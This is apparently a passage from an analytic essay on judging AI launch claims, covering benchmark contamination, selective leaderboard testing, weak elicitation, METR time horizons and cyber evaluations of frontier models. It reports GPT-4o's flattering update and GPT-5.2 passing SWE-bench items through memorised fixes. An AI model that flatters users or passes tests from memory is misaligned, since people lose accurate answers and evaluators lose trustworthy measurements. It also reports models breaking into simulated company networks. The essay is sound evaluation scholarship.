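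The claim did not apply to the models people could use that week. When outside researchers gave the same problems to the public models, the best got 13 points, too few even for a bronze medal. Google handled this better than Meta had. When it released a faster version of its olympiad model to subscribers in August, it said this version had reached only bronze level in its own tests.

The public couldn't try Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic reported flaws in operating systems and browsers, including thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

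The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, had access to Claude Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI concluded that the model was a step up from earlier ones, at a time when AI's hacking abilities were already improving quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network was weakly defended, with no human defenders or security monitoring.

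A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, an increase from three to six could easily be due to chance. The model also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts, and this is better evidence of progress.

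These tests support Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually capable, but AISI didn't count the flaws that Anthropic said it had found. AISI also didn't test how often the model could break into a well-defended browser, which Anthropic's own Firefox test hadn't settled either.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The benchmark results are good evidence that Mythos wasn't unique for long, but they don't show that Anthropic exaggerated what it could do, because two companies can make the same advance within weeks of each other. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of exaggeration, since most people who could use GPT-5.5 had no wish to attack anyone, and a model can be dangerous when used by a few people without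 causing a disaster in its first month.

OpenAI made a more specific claim about GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that the company had significantly strengthened its safeguards as a result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

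The first outside evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Astra scored 100% on Irregular's tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At avoiding detection, it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. Irregular also did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets, which are the focus of both of OpenAI's conditions. In the autumn of 2026, a reader could reasonably have suspected that OpenAI had rated the model a little too high.

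AISI's next test moved the evidence in OpenAI's favor. AISI had built a new simulated network called Zero Energy, which follows many practices security experts recommend and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and rated it "Critical" too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

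GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in 20, so the real rate on this network is probably higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In this case, the developer judged its model's ability more accurately than the government testers did.

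The test supported the claim, but it had limits. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could make them do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Zero Energy is also a single simulated network, whereas OpenAI's first condition is about many real ones, so the result bears mainly on the second condition.

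These limits may also explain why Irregular and AISI got such different results. A network can follow good practice and still be easier to enter than a fully hardened target, particularly when nobody is monitoring it, so both organizations could be right.

Even an independent evaluation can be publicized without its context. Constantin's headline gives only the best of 12 results, much as a launch page would: GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took five hours. The median was 15.4 hours, which is also remarkable. The fastest run cost an estimated $50 and the median run $168.

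### Why six failures in ten is not a failure rate

Six of the ten claims shrank or collapsed, and four held. These ten don't show how often launch claims in general are wrong, because they are famous cases, and a claim that collapses is much more likely to become famous than one that turns out to be correct. People rarely write articles about a retest that gets roughly the number the developer published. Millions of people heard that GPT-4's bar exam percentile was doubtful, but few could name a dispute about any of the other exams in the same table of OpenAI's report, which covered more than 30.

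By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure among famous claims are the true odds multiplied by how much likelier a failure is to become famous than a confirmation. The odds among these ten claims are 6 to 4, but nobody knows the multiplier:

| How much likelier a failure is to become famous | True failure rate that would produce six failures in ten |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 60% |
| 5 times | 23% |
| 40 times | 4% |

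Even if these ten cases were a random sample, they would be too few to measure a rate precisely. Chan's view that specific claims about scores are nearly always right would fit the bottom row, but it was one researcher's judgment from experience, not a count.

The bias sometimes favors developers. Many launch claims are never tested, either because they are too vague, like "the world's most intelligent model," or because they depend on private material, like the claim about Stripe's migration. Some of these are probably false, but they won't appear in a list of failed claims. On the other hand, people rarely notice when a developer has been too modest, because there is less demand for articles explaining that a model is slightly better than its maker said than for articles about exaggeration.

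It is unclear what should count as one claim. OpenAI's report contained a correct multiple-choice score for GPT-4, a debatable essay score and a misleading percentile, which could count as one failed claim or as three claims with different results. For o3, the number OpenAI published held up, but the one it announced did not. Counting sentences in press releases will turn up many more failures than counting figures in tables.

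A fair count would have to start from the announcements. Someone could take every launch by the main developers in one year and copy out each claim before looking for later tests. For each claim, they would then record whether anyone had tested it, whether the tester had used the same model version and the same amount of computing power, and how far apart the results were. They should also publish the number of untested claims, because a 4% failure rate among tested claims would be much less reassuring if nobody had tested most of the claims.

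## How far can structured evaluations be trusted?

A count like that would assume each later test is right, but tests can be wrong too. A high score, like praise, is strong evidence only if a weaker model would seldom get it. The same standard applies to low scores, because a good model can fail a bad test. One of the best-known AI benchmarks turned out to give misleading scores in both directions.

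### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the usual test of how well models write code. It has 500 problems, each based on a real report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was at the time, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks. OpenAI made this version in August 2024 by having programmers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and remove unfair ones.

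In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, so it took 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced programmers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

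Most of the faults were in the tests, which determine whether a fix passes. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description mentioned only one.

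OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, it amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. If the rest are fair, a model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models already scored 81%, which left very little room to distinguish them from better ones.

Some models also passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in the software around version 4.1. This is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The 12 projects are public, so developers who train on public code easily collect the fixes and release notes.

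OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could recite the fix or the exact wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

The faulty tests made scores too low and the contamination made them too high, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancelled out. If a model can recite a fix, it has seen that fix before, but this doesn't show how many of its passes came from memory. OpenAI had a motive to retire the benchmark, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score. But the examples it published reflect as badly on its own model as on its rivals'. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found some contamination, but less.

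### Choosing the best of 27

A developer can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena, a site that ranks models by user votes, before it launched Llama 4. LMArena let some developers do this and withhold the scores they didn't like.

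If all 27 versions were equally good and luck in the voting gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the true level on average. A developer that reports only that score benefits from selection in the same way as one that prints five quotations from 50 testers.

LMArena replied that the boost is small and fades as more people vote on the released model. That addresses the point about luck, but not cases where the developer releases a different version from the one it tested, as Meta did with Llama 4.

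Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which developers could use for training. When the researchers trained a model on such data, its win rate on a benchmark made from LMArena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can improve this way without having seen the test's answers, by learning what the site's users tend to ask and which style of answer they prefer. This tuning is harder to detect than contamination because there is no leaked answer to find. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete with those of the companies they criticized.

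A poor scoring rule can reward useless answers even if nobody is trying to exploit it. *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hungarian model that scored 0 for summarizing texts and 1.2 out of 100 for giving relevant answers. The same model scored highest in its group for avoiding toxic language and staying faithful to a source. Empty or repetitive text scores well on tests of those qualities because it contains nothing offensive and makes no false statements.

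### A tie that became a 16-point gap

Osváth and colleagues audited three projects that had built language models for Hungarian and found contamination in two. ChatPULI's developers had trained it on 7,344 prompts from a benchmark, and acknowledged that this explained part of its improvement. The OTP models' developers had built two of their tests from the same collection of text that they used for training. Outsiders cannot rerun those tests because the developers never released the models.

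The third project shows how a test can go wrong without contamination. Its makers adapted Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, to Hungarian and called the result Racka-4B. They reported nearly equal average scores, 45.4 for Racka and 45.3 for the original. But Qwen3-4B works best when it reasons step by step before answering. On most of the benchmarks, the makers' software only checked which of the offered answers a model rated most probable, so Qwen3-4B could not reason first.

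Osváth and colleagues let both models reason and ran each test five times. The original model averaged about 71 and Racka about 55. Bad settings had made both score too low the first time and had hidden this gap of almost 16 points. The auditors weren't entirely neutral, since their institute had released two of the other models they tested. They reported that one of those was worse than the model it came from on four of five benchmarks, and that the other was better on four of five.

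The prompts, tools and computing effort that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance are called elicitation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks how AI companies handle safety, collected more examples of weak elicitation in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The table adds the Hungarian result to three of them:

| Model and test | Weaker setup | Stronger setup | What differed |
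|---|---|---|---|
| A Meta model on a set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers redid the tests |
| A Google DeepMind model on an AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The model got several attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic ran the first test and METR the second |
| Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks in Hungarian | 45.3 | 71.0 | The model could reason before answering |

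When Anthropic tested the next model, Sonnet 3.7, on the same part of RE-Bench, the model scored 0.24. The scores of the two Claude versions therefore differed by 0.03, a tenth of the 0.30 gap between two testers' scores for one version. Anthropic warned, however, that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman also calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the typical error is.

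Giving a model extra attempts doesn't always make a test fairer. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, but the 80% figure applies only to a user who can easily recognize the good answer.

### Models that pass almost everything

A benchmark can distinguish between models only in the middle of its range. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that bad and terrible models both score 0%, while very good and even better ones both score 100%. Models now improve so fast that they don't spend long between those extremes.

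METR tried to avoid this with a measure that has no maximum. It gives models tasks that human experts have also done, and estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

The scale has no upper limit, but the supply of long tasks is limited. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Even this imprecise estimate was useful. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March that guess already seemed much too cautious.

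The measure is also easy to influence because it includes few long tasks. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* notes that one important range of lengths contained only 14 tasks, so passing one or two more could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were security puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which developers train models for anyway. This training would affect the score in much the same way as deliberately targeting METR's measure, which the post doesn't accuse developers of doing.

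Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours. Having two people complete each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, before paying anyone to design them.

METR released an updated set of tasks on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, because few people have done the tasks.

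METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's original data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make an individual time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A 1.5-fold difference between two models' horizons is therefore smaller than the possible error. This matters less when the models are compared on the same tasks, because both horizons may be off in the same direction.

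Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Passing the test and doing the job

Code can pass every test and still be no good to the people who maintain it, for example because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none that a project could have accepted unchanged.

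Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, grades a model's code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it into the project. An employer can learn much more about whether programmers could use the code from Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% than from the 81% on SWE-bench Verified, though the lower score looks less impressive. But maintainers disagree about what is acceptable, so the score depends on their taste, or on how well the benchmark imitates it.

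METR had the same difficulty when it added tasks that require judgment to its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

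These results rely on the opinions of a small group of people about a small number of tasks, although every model went through the same procedure, which isn't true of testimonials. The alternative is to test only what a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the speedup it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have focused their training. Progress on other work may have been slower.

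Records of real use suggest a large gap between benchmark results and performance in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. In that work, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 10 or 15 minutes. Benchmark-based estimates of that task length were 33 times as long for OpenAI's model and 41 times as long for Google's.

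Those ratios are probably too high. Naam, an investor and author, didn't have METR's measurements for these models and inferred them from the models' general benchmark scores. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible for any model. But a 33-fold error is hard to explain away completely, and the companies had no reason to make their own models look worse.

### Who runs the tests

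Developers test their own models and often compare the results with numbers reported by other developers. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) randomly sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Only eight reran the rival models under the same conditions, and 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports.

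Copying a rival model's score instead of measuring it can make a comparison misleading. Qwen3-4B scored 45 with one group's settings and 71 with another's, so a developer that copied the lower figure could appear to beat it with a much worse model. Sometimes a developer has to copy scores because it can't run the rival's model, but it should at least mark which ones it copied.

Türkoğlu had two AI models read the reports, a third settle their disagreements and a script check their quotations, but no person has checked the results yet. The sample also left out models with no linked paper, which are the worst documented, so the true share with outside testing may be lower than a fifth. But outsiders can test an open-weight model after release even if its report doesn't mention them.

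When developers keep a model to themselves, readers depend on them to explain what its test results mean, and Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that they usually don't. In the system card for o3, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests it reported, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its danger threshold, without explaining why or stating what score would have changed its mind. Stein-Perlman makes similar criticisms of Google DeepMind, which gave no human scores for comparison, and of Anthropic, which mentioned thresholds but mostly didn't explain them.

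The companies can partly justify withholding details of their bioweapons tests, because a detailed description might help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, accept this but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because companies also leave out harmless details. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people who had only the internet scored 25%, and the danger threshold was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic never explained whether a score could go above 100%.

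Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger. They argue that a low score on such tests is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, since answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing one. Stein-Perlman's examples show that a low score is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to get a high one, and a company that would have to pay for extra safeguards has little reason to try.

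An outside tester has less reason to be lenient, but usually needs the developer's cooperation. Ho and Berg note that third parties often can't get the newest models before release. The British government pays for the AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget, but a developer can still decide whether the institute sees a model early. METR had to give Anthropic the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. Private testers may also need developers' money. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, and LMArena sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks.

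None of this shows that these organizations slant their results. AISI and METR have both published findings that developers wouldn't have chosen. The greater risk is that a tester avoids awkward questions, or that developers give access to the testers they find easiest to work with. Readers can check who paid for the test, who picked the model version and whether the developer could have stopped publication.

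### What users notice first

Someone who designs a test has to decide in advance what to look for, so users often notice new failures first. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By the company's account, the update did well in its tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for excessive flattery. It released the update because the scores were good, but the testers' vague impression turned out to be better evidence. Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and the company withdrew the update.

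Like the early reports of drug reactions that Venning traced, a warning of this kind is useful even if it doesn't show how common a problem is, because someone can then test for it.

Users can also notice improvements that evaluators haven't measured. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the progress in coding during 2025 came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, software that lets a model edit files and run programs, which METR wasn't using in its tests. Many programmers described a sudden improvement that November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and a big update to Claude Code. They may have exaggerated it, since He and colleagues saw no jump at the company they studied. Even so, METR's chart alone couldn't show how well models worked with the tools people were using.

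Tests are also a poor guide to how a model performs on very long projects. If 50 tasks of 32 hours each cost a million dollars, nobody is going to pay experts to repeat 50 projects that take three months each. A company that has used a model on one codebase for months knows whether the model's early changes caused problems later. The company's account of those problems is more useful than its estimate of the time saved, which is still a guess.

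People also try things that no evaluator would have thought to include. One example is the Anthropic employee's request that led to Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. And when a developer hasn't released a model or let outsiders test it, the developer's employees may be the only people who can report on it.

### A developer's score or its staff's word

A developer's score on a public benchmark usually deserves more trust than its employees' praise. The benchmark's creators chose the tasks, the developer has to count failures as well as successes, and outsiders may catch a false number. But the score is good evidence only about the ability the benchmark measures, under the settings the developer used.

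Many scores in launch material lack those advantages. When Silas Alberti of Cognition praised Astra for its results on one of Cognition's internal benchmarks, readers couldn't see the tasks or rerun them. They had to trust that the test was fair and that Cognition hadn't picked the most flattering of several tests. Because someone followed a procedure to produce it, a score like that deserves more weight than a customer's opinion, but only a little more.

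For dangerous abilities, testimonials can deserve more weight than structured evaluations, because testers who fail to draw out a model's full abilities can get a reassuringly low score without anybody lying. If employees who have used the model say it worries them, their word may be better evidence than the score.

The developers of Racka-4B offered both testimony and a test score, and both were misleading. They left international models out of one comparison because, in their experience, these tended to do worse than models trained in Hungary. They gave no measurements to support this, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o led a Hungarian benchmark used elsewhere in the same paper. For Racka's score, however, they had named the testing software and its settings. This allowed Osváth and colleagues to find the mistake and rerun the test, which nobody could have done with a claim based only on the developers'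 experience.

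## How can testimonials and test results be combined in numbers?

A reader can combine praise and a test result by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose a developer calls its new model a large advance, and the reader takes this to mean that the model completes at least 1.5 times as many real programming tasks as the developer's previous one. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Say three in ten of the developer's past launches met that standard, so the reader starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The launch page prints five glowing quotations from 50 testers, which has a ratio of 1.76 (about 1.8 before). Then an independent evaluation comes out, and its result has a ratio of 6:

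- After the quotations: 3/7 × 1.76 = 0.75, or 43%
- After a favorable evaluation: 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, or 82%
- After an equally strong unfavorable one: 0.75 / 6 = 0.13, or 11%

If a pass has a likelihood ratio of 6 and a fail is equally strong evidence in the other direction, the evaluation passes six in seven of the models that are large advances and one in seven of the others. Real tests are seldom this symmetrical. Evaluators who are bad at elicitation might pass only 60% of the large advances and 10% of the rest. A pass then still has a ratio of 6, but a fail has a ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and leaves the reader with a 25% probability that the model is a large advance, instead of 11%.

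The next table changes one input at a time:

| Input that changes | After a favorable evaluation | After an unfavorable evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 11% |
| Starting probability of 10% | 54% | 3% |
| Starting probability of 50% | 91% | 23% |
| Quotations with a ratio of 1 | 72% | 7% |
| Quotations with a ratio of 3 | 89% | 18% |
| Evaluation with a ratio of 2 | 60% | 27% |
| Evaluation with a ratio of 20 | 94% | 4% |

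The quotations matter least. Ignoring them changes the reader's estimate by ten percentage points after a good test result and by four after a bad one. It is more useful to find out how the developer's past launches turned out, or how good the evaluation was, than to study the wording of the praise.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the quotations and the evaluation are independent evidence. Suppose the customers were enthusiastic only because they had seen the model's score on a benchmark, and the evaluators then reran the same benchmark. The quotations would add nothing to the evaluators' result, so the right answer would be 72%.

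### Five employees, one opinion

Treating testimonials from a group of employees as independent can be a much bigger mistake. If one employee's praise has a ratio of 2, five independent employees would have a combined ratio of 2⁵, or 32, which would move a reader from 30% to 93%. But colleagues usually share much of their information. Wilson (2017) points out in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* that most mathematical methods for combining experts' opinions assume that the experts are independent.

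Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for J people whose opinions all have the same correlation, ρ, with each other:

equivalent number of independent people = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

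Five staff whose views correlate at 0.8 amount to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent reports. Their combined praise has a likelihood ratio of roughly 2^1.2, or 2.3, and raises the reader's probability from 30% to 49%. One employee would have raised it to 46%. Adding more employees hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that limit is 1.25, even with a thousand employees.

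A correlation of 0.8 isn't unusual in published studies. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 between economic models. These figures probably overstate the problem, which is shared errors, because experts also agree when they are all right. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) looked at where the true answers fell within each expert's stated range across 40 panels and found an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, five people provide about as much evidence as two independent people. Employees of one company may well be more alike than the scientists on those panels.

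The formula is only an approximation here because it assumes that everyone's estimates are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other. It applies to numerical estimates rather than praise, and it doesn't correct for errors that everyone shares, such as overestimating the time AI saves.

The formula is still useful for deciding whom to read next. Two testers whose views correlate at 0.2 count as 1.7 independent people, which is more than the five employees do. Once someone has read a few posts by a developer's staff, one outsider's review will usually add more than twenty more staff posts.

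### What to do with "four times"

A testimonial that claims a quantity needs a corrected number rather than a probability. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 4 times from Mythos Preview, in what METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives a corrected uplift of about 2.7 times.

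That is a reasonable central guess, but the trial was small, and other assumptions about the error give very different answers:

| Assumption about the staff's error | Corrected speed |
|---|---|
| They made none | 4 times |
| A ratio of 1.3, the low end for the trial | 3.1 times |
| A ratio of 1.5 | 2.7 times |
| A ratio of 1.7, the high end for the trial | 2.4 times |
| They missed 39 minutes per 100, as in the trial | 1.6 times |

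Other research suggests correcting testimonials downward but doesn't show by how much. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that the benefits looked strongest when people reported their own impressions, while objective measurements had many more neutral and negative results. METR has seen the same gap between surveys and experiments. But most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so some of the gap may be due to models improving in the meantime.

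The 2.7 may also reflect speed rather than value. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which can overstate the gain in value. In METR's survey, the medians were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. If the same proportions held at Anthropic, a speed of 2.7 times would mean an increase in value of 1.3 to 1.8 times. This second correction is even less reliable than the first because it compares one set of self-reports with another.

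A careful reader might therefore estimate a speedup of between 1.2 and 4 times, probably about 2. Where the true value lies in that wide range matters a great deal. Redwood Research wrote that its median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years if Mythos really made all of Anthropic's employees work four times as fast.

### Rough weights for each kind of report

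The weights in the next table are likelihood ratios. They are guesses based on the evidence about selection, financial stakes and misjudgment, and nobody has measured them. Each weight covers all the reports of that kind about one model, because these reports tend to repeat each other.

| Kind of testimonial | The model did this once | It is reliable | It beats another model | It saves this much time | AI progress has sped up | Main reason |
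|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' statements | 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | They would praise almost any new model |
| Employees' posts | 5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2 | They know the model well, but share a stake and the same information |
| Customers quoted by the developer | 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 | The developer leaves out disappointed customers |
| Early testers' own reviews | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | They can publish complaints, but want early access again |
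| Users without early access | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | They owe the developer nothing, but enthusiasts post most |
| Staff surveys | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | They include unimpressed staff, but rely on people's impressions |
| Admissions against the speaker's interest | 10 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 5 | Few people would make one up |

In the last row, the developer reports that the claim is false, for example by saying that a rival's model is better, so the weight counts against the claim.

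The weights for a single success are high because people rarely misremember whether a program ran, and lying about something specific is risky. If the output is public, readers can check it and don't need a weight. The weights for time saved are low in every row, even for people with no stake, because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without AI. Employees get more weight on the pace of progress because they have used models that outsiders haven't.

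These weights are for typical reports, and details such as the number of failed attempts can justify a much higher one.

### How to collect better testimonials

A developer could make its testimonials much stronger evidence by choosing testers at random and publishing every reply. Suppose again that half of all testers love a good model and a tenth love a mediocre one. If three of five randomly chosen testers love the new model and two don't, the ratio is (0.5³ × 0.5²) / (0.1³ × 0.9²), or about 39. These mixed replies are therefore far better evidence than the five perfect quotations, which had a ratio of 1.76.

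The developer should also write fair questions before anyone tries the model. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* warns that positively worded questions can hide bad results. Someone who disagrees that "AI makes me faster" may have slowed down or noticed no difference. For estimates, *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-question format that asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the person is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Earlier research found that this format reduced overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles.

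METR suggests surveying managers and people who study productivity, who may be more objective than the programmers themselves. The median respondent in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considered this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay. It also proposes randomly taking away some people's access for a month, so that respondents have a reason to answer accurately.

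Logs would let other people check a testimonial. Stripe, for example, could have shown an outside reviewer a log of Fable 5's migration without publishing its code.

### Two models, one user

In medicine, a single-patient (N-of-1) trial tests which of two treatments works better for one person. The patient takes each treatment for a while, in random order, and repeats this several times. *The N-of-1 Trials and where to use them in Rheumatology* explains that the patient serves as their own control, and that ideally neither the patient nor the doctor knows which treatment is which.

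A programmer could compare two AI models in the same way. Their code editor would label the models A and B and use each on one of two similar tasks, in random order. After each pair, the programmer would record which task went better, without knowing which model did it. If the models were equally good, the new one would win nine or more of ten pairs only about 1% of the time. If the new one would win 80% of pairs in the long run, exactly nine wins would be 27 times as probable as if the two were equal. One user's blinded comparison can therefore be much stronger evidence than a page of quotations, though only about that user's work.

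*A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions that suit n-of-1 trials. The illness should be stable, the treatments should start and stop working quickly, and there should be an objective measure of success. Comparisons of AI models meet only some of these conditions. A programmer can switch models instantly, but tasks vary a lot, and messy code from one model can slow down the other the next day. Researchers would probably need more than ten paired comparisons, and should use each model on a separate part of the codebase.

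Users may also recognize a model from its style or speed. At the end, the researchers could ask them to guess which model was which, and trust the result less if they guess well. Even when blinding works, people may judge a model's style rather than its capabilities. LMArena hides the models' names from its voters, and they still preferred the long, chatty answers of Meta's experimental model.

The evidence that single-patient trials improve patients' health is weak. Samuel and colleagues found 12 randomized trials that compared them with usual care, eight of which had published results. Only one found a significant benefit on its main outcome, and it hadn't properly randomized its patients. Most were too small to detect a modest benefit, so the results don't show that the method fails. The randomized trials also measured whether patients' health improved, while a programmer would want to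 know which option is better. A single-patient trial can correctly identify the better of two drugs even if the difference is too small to improve the patient's health much.

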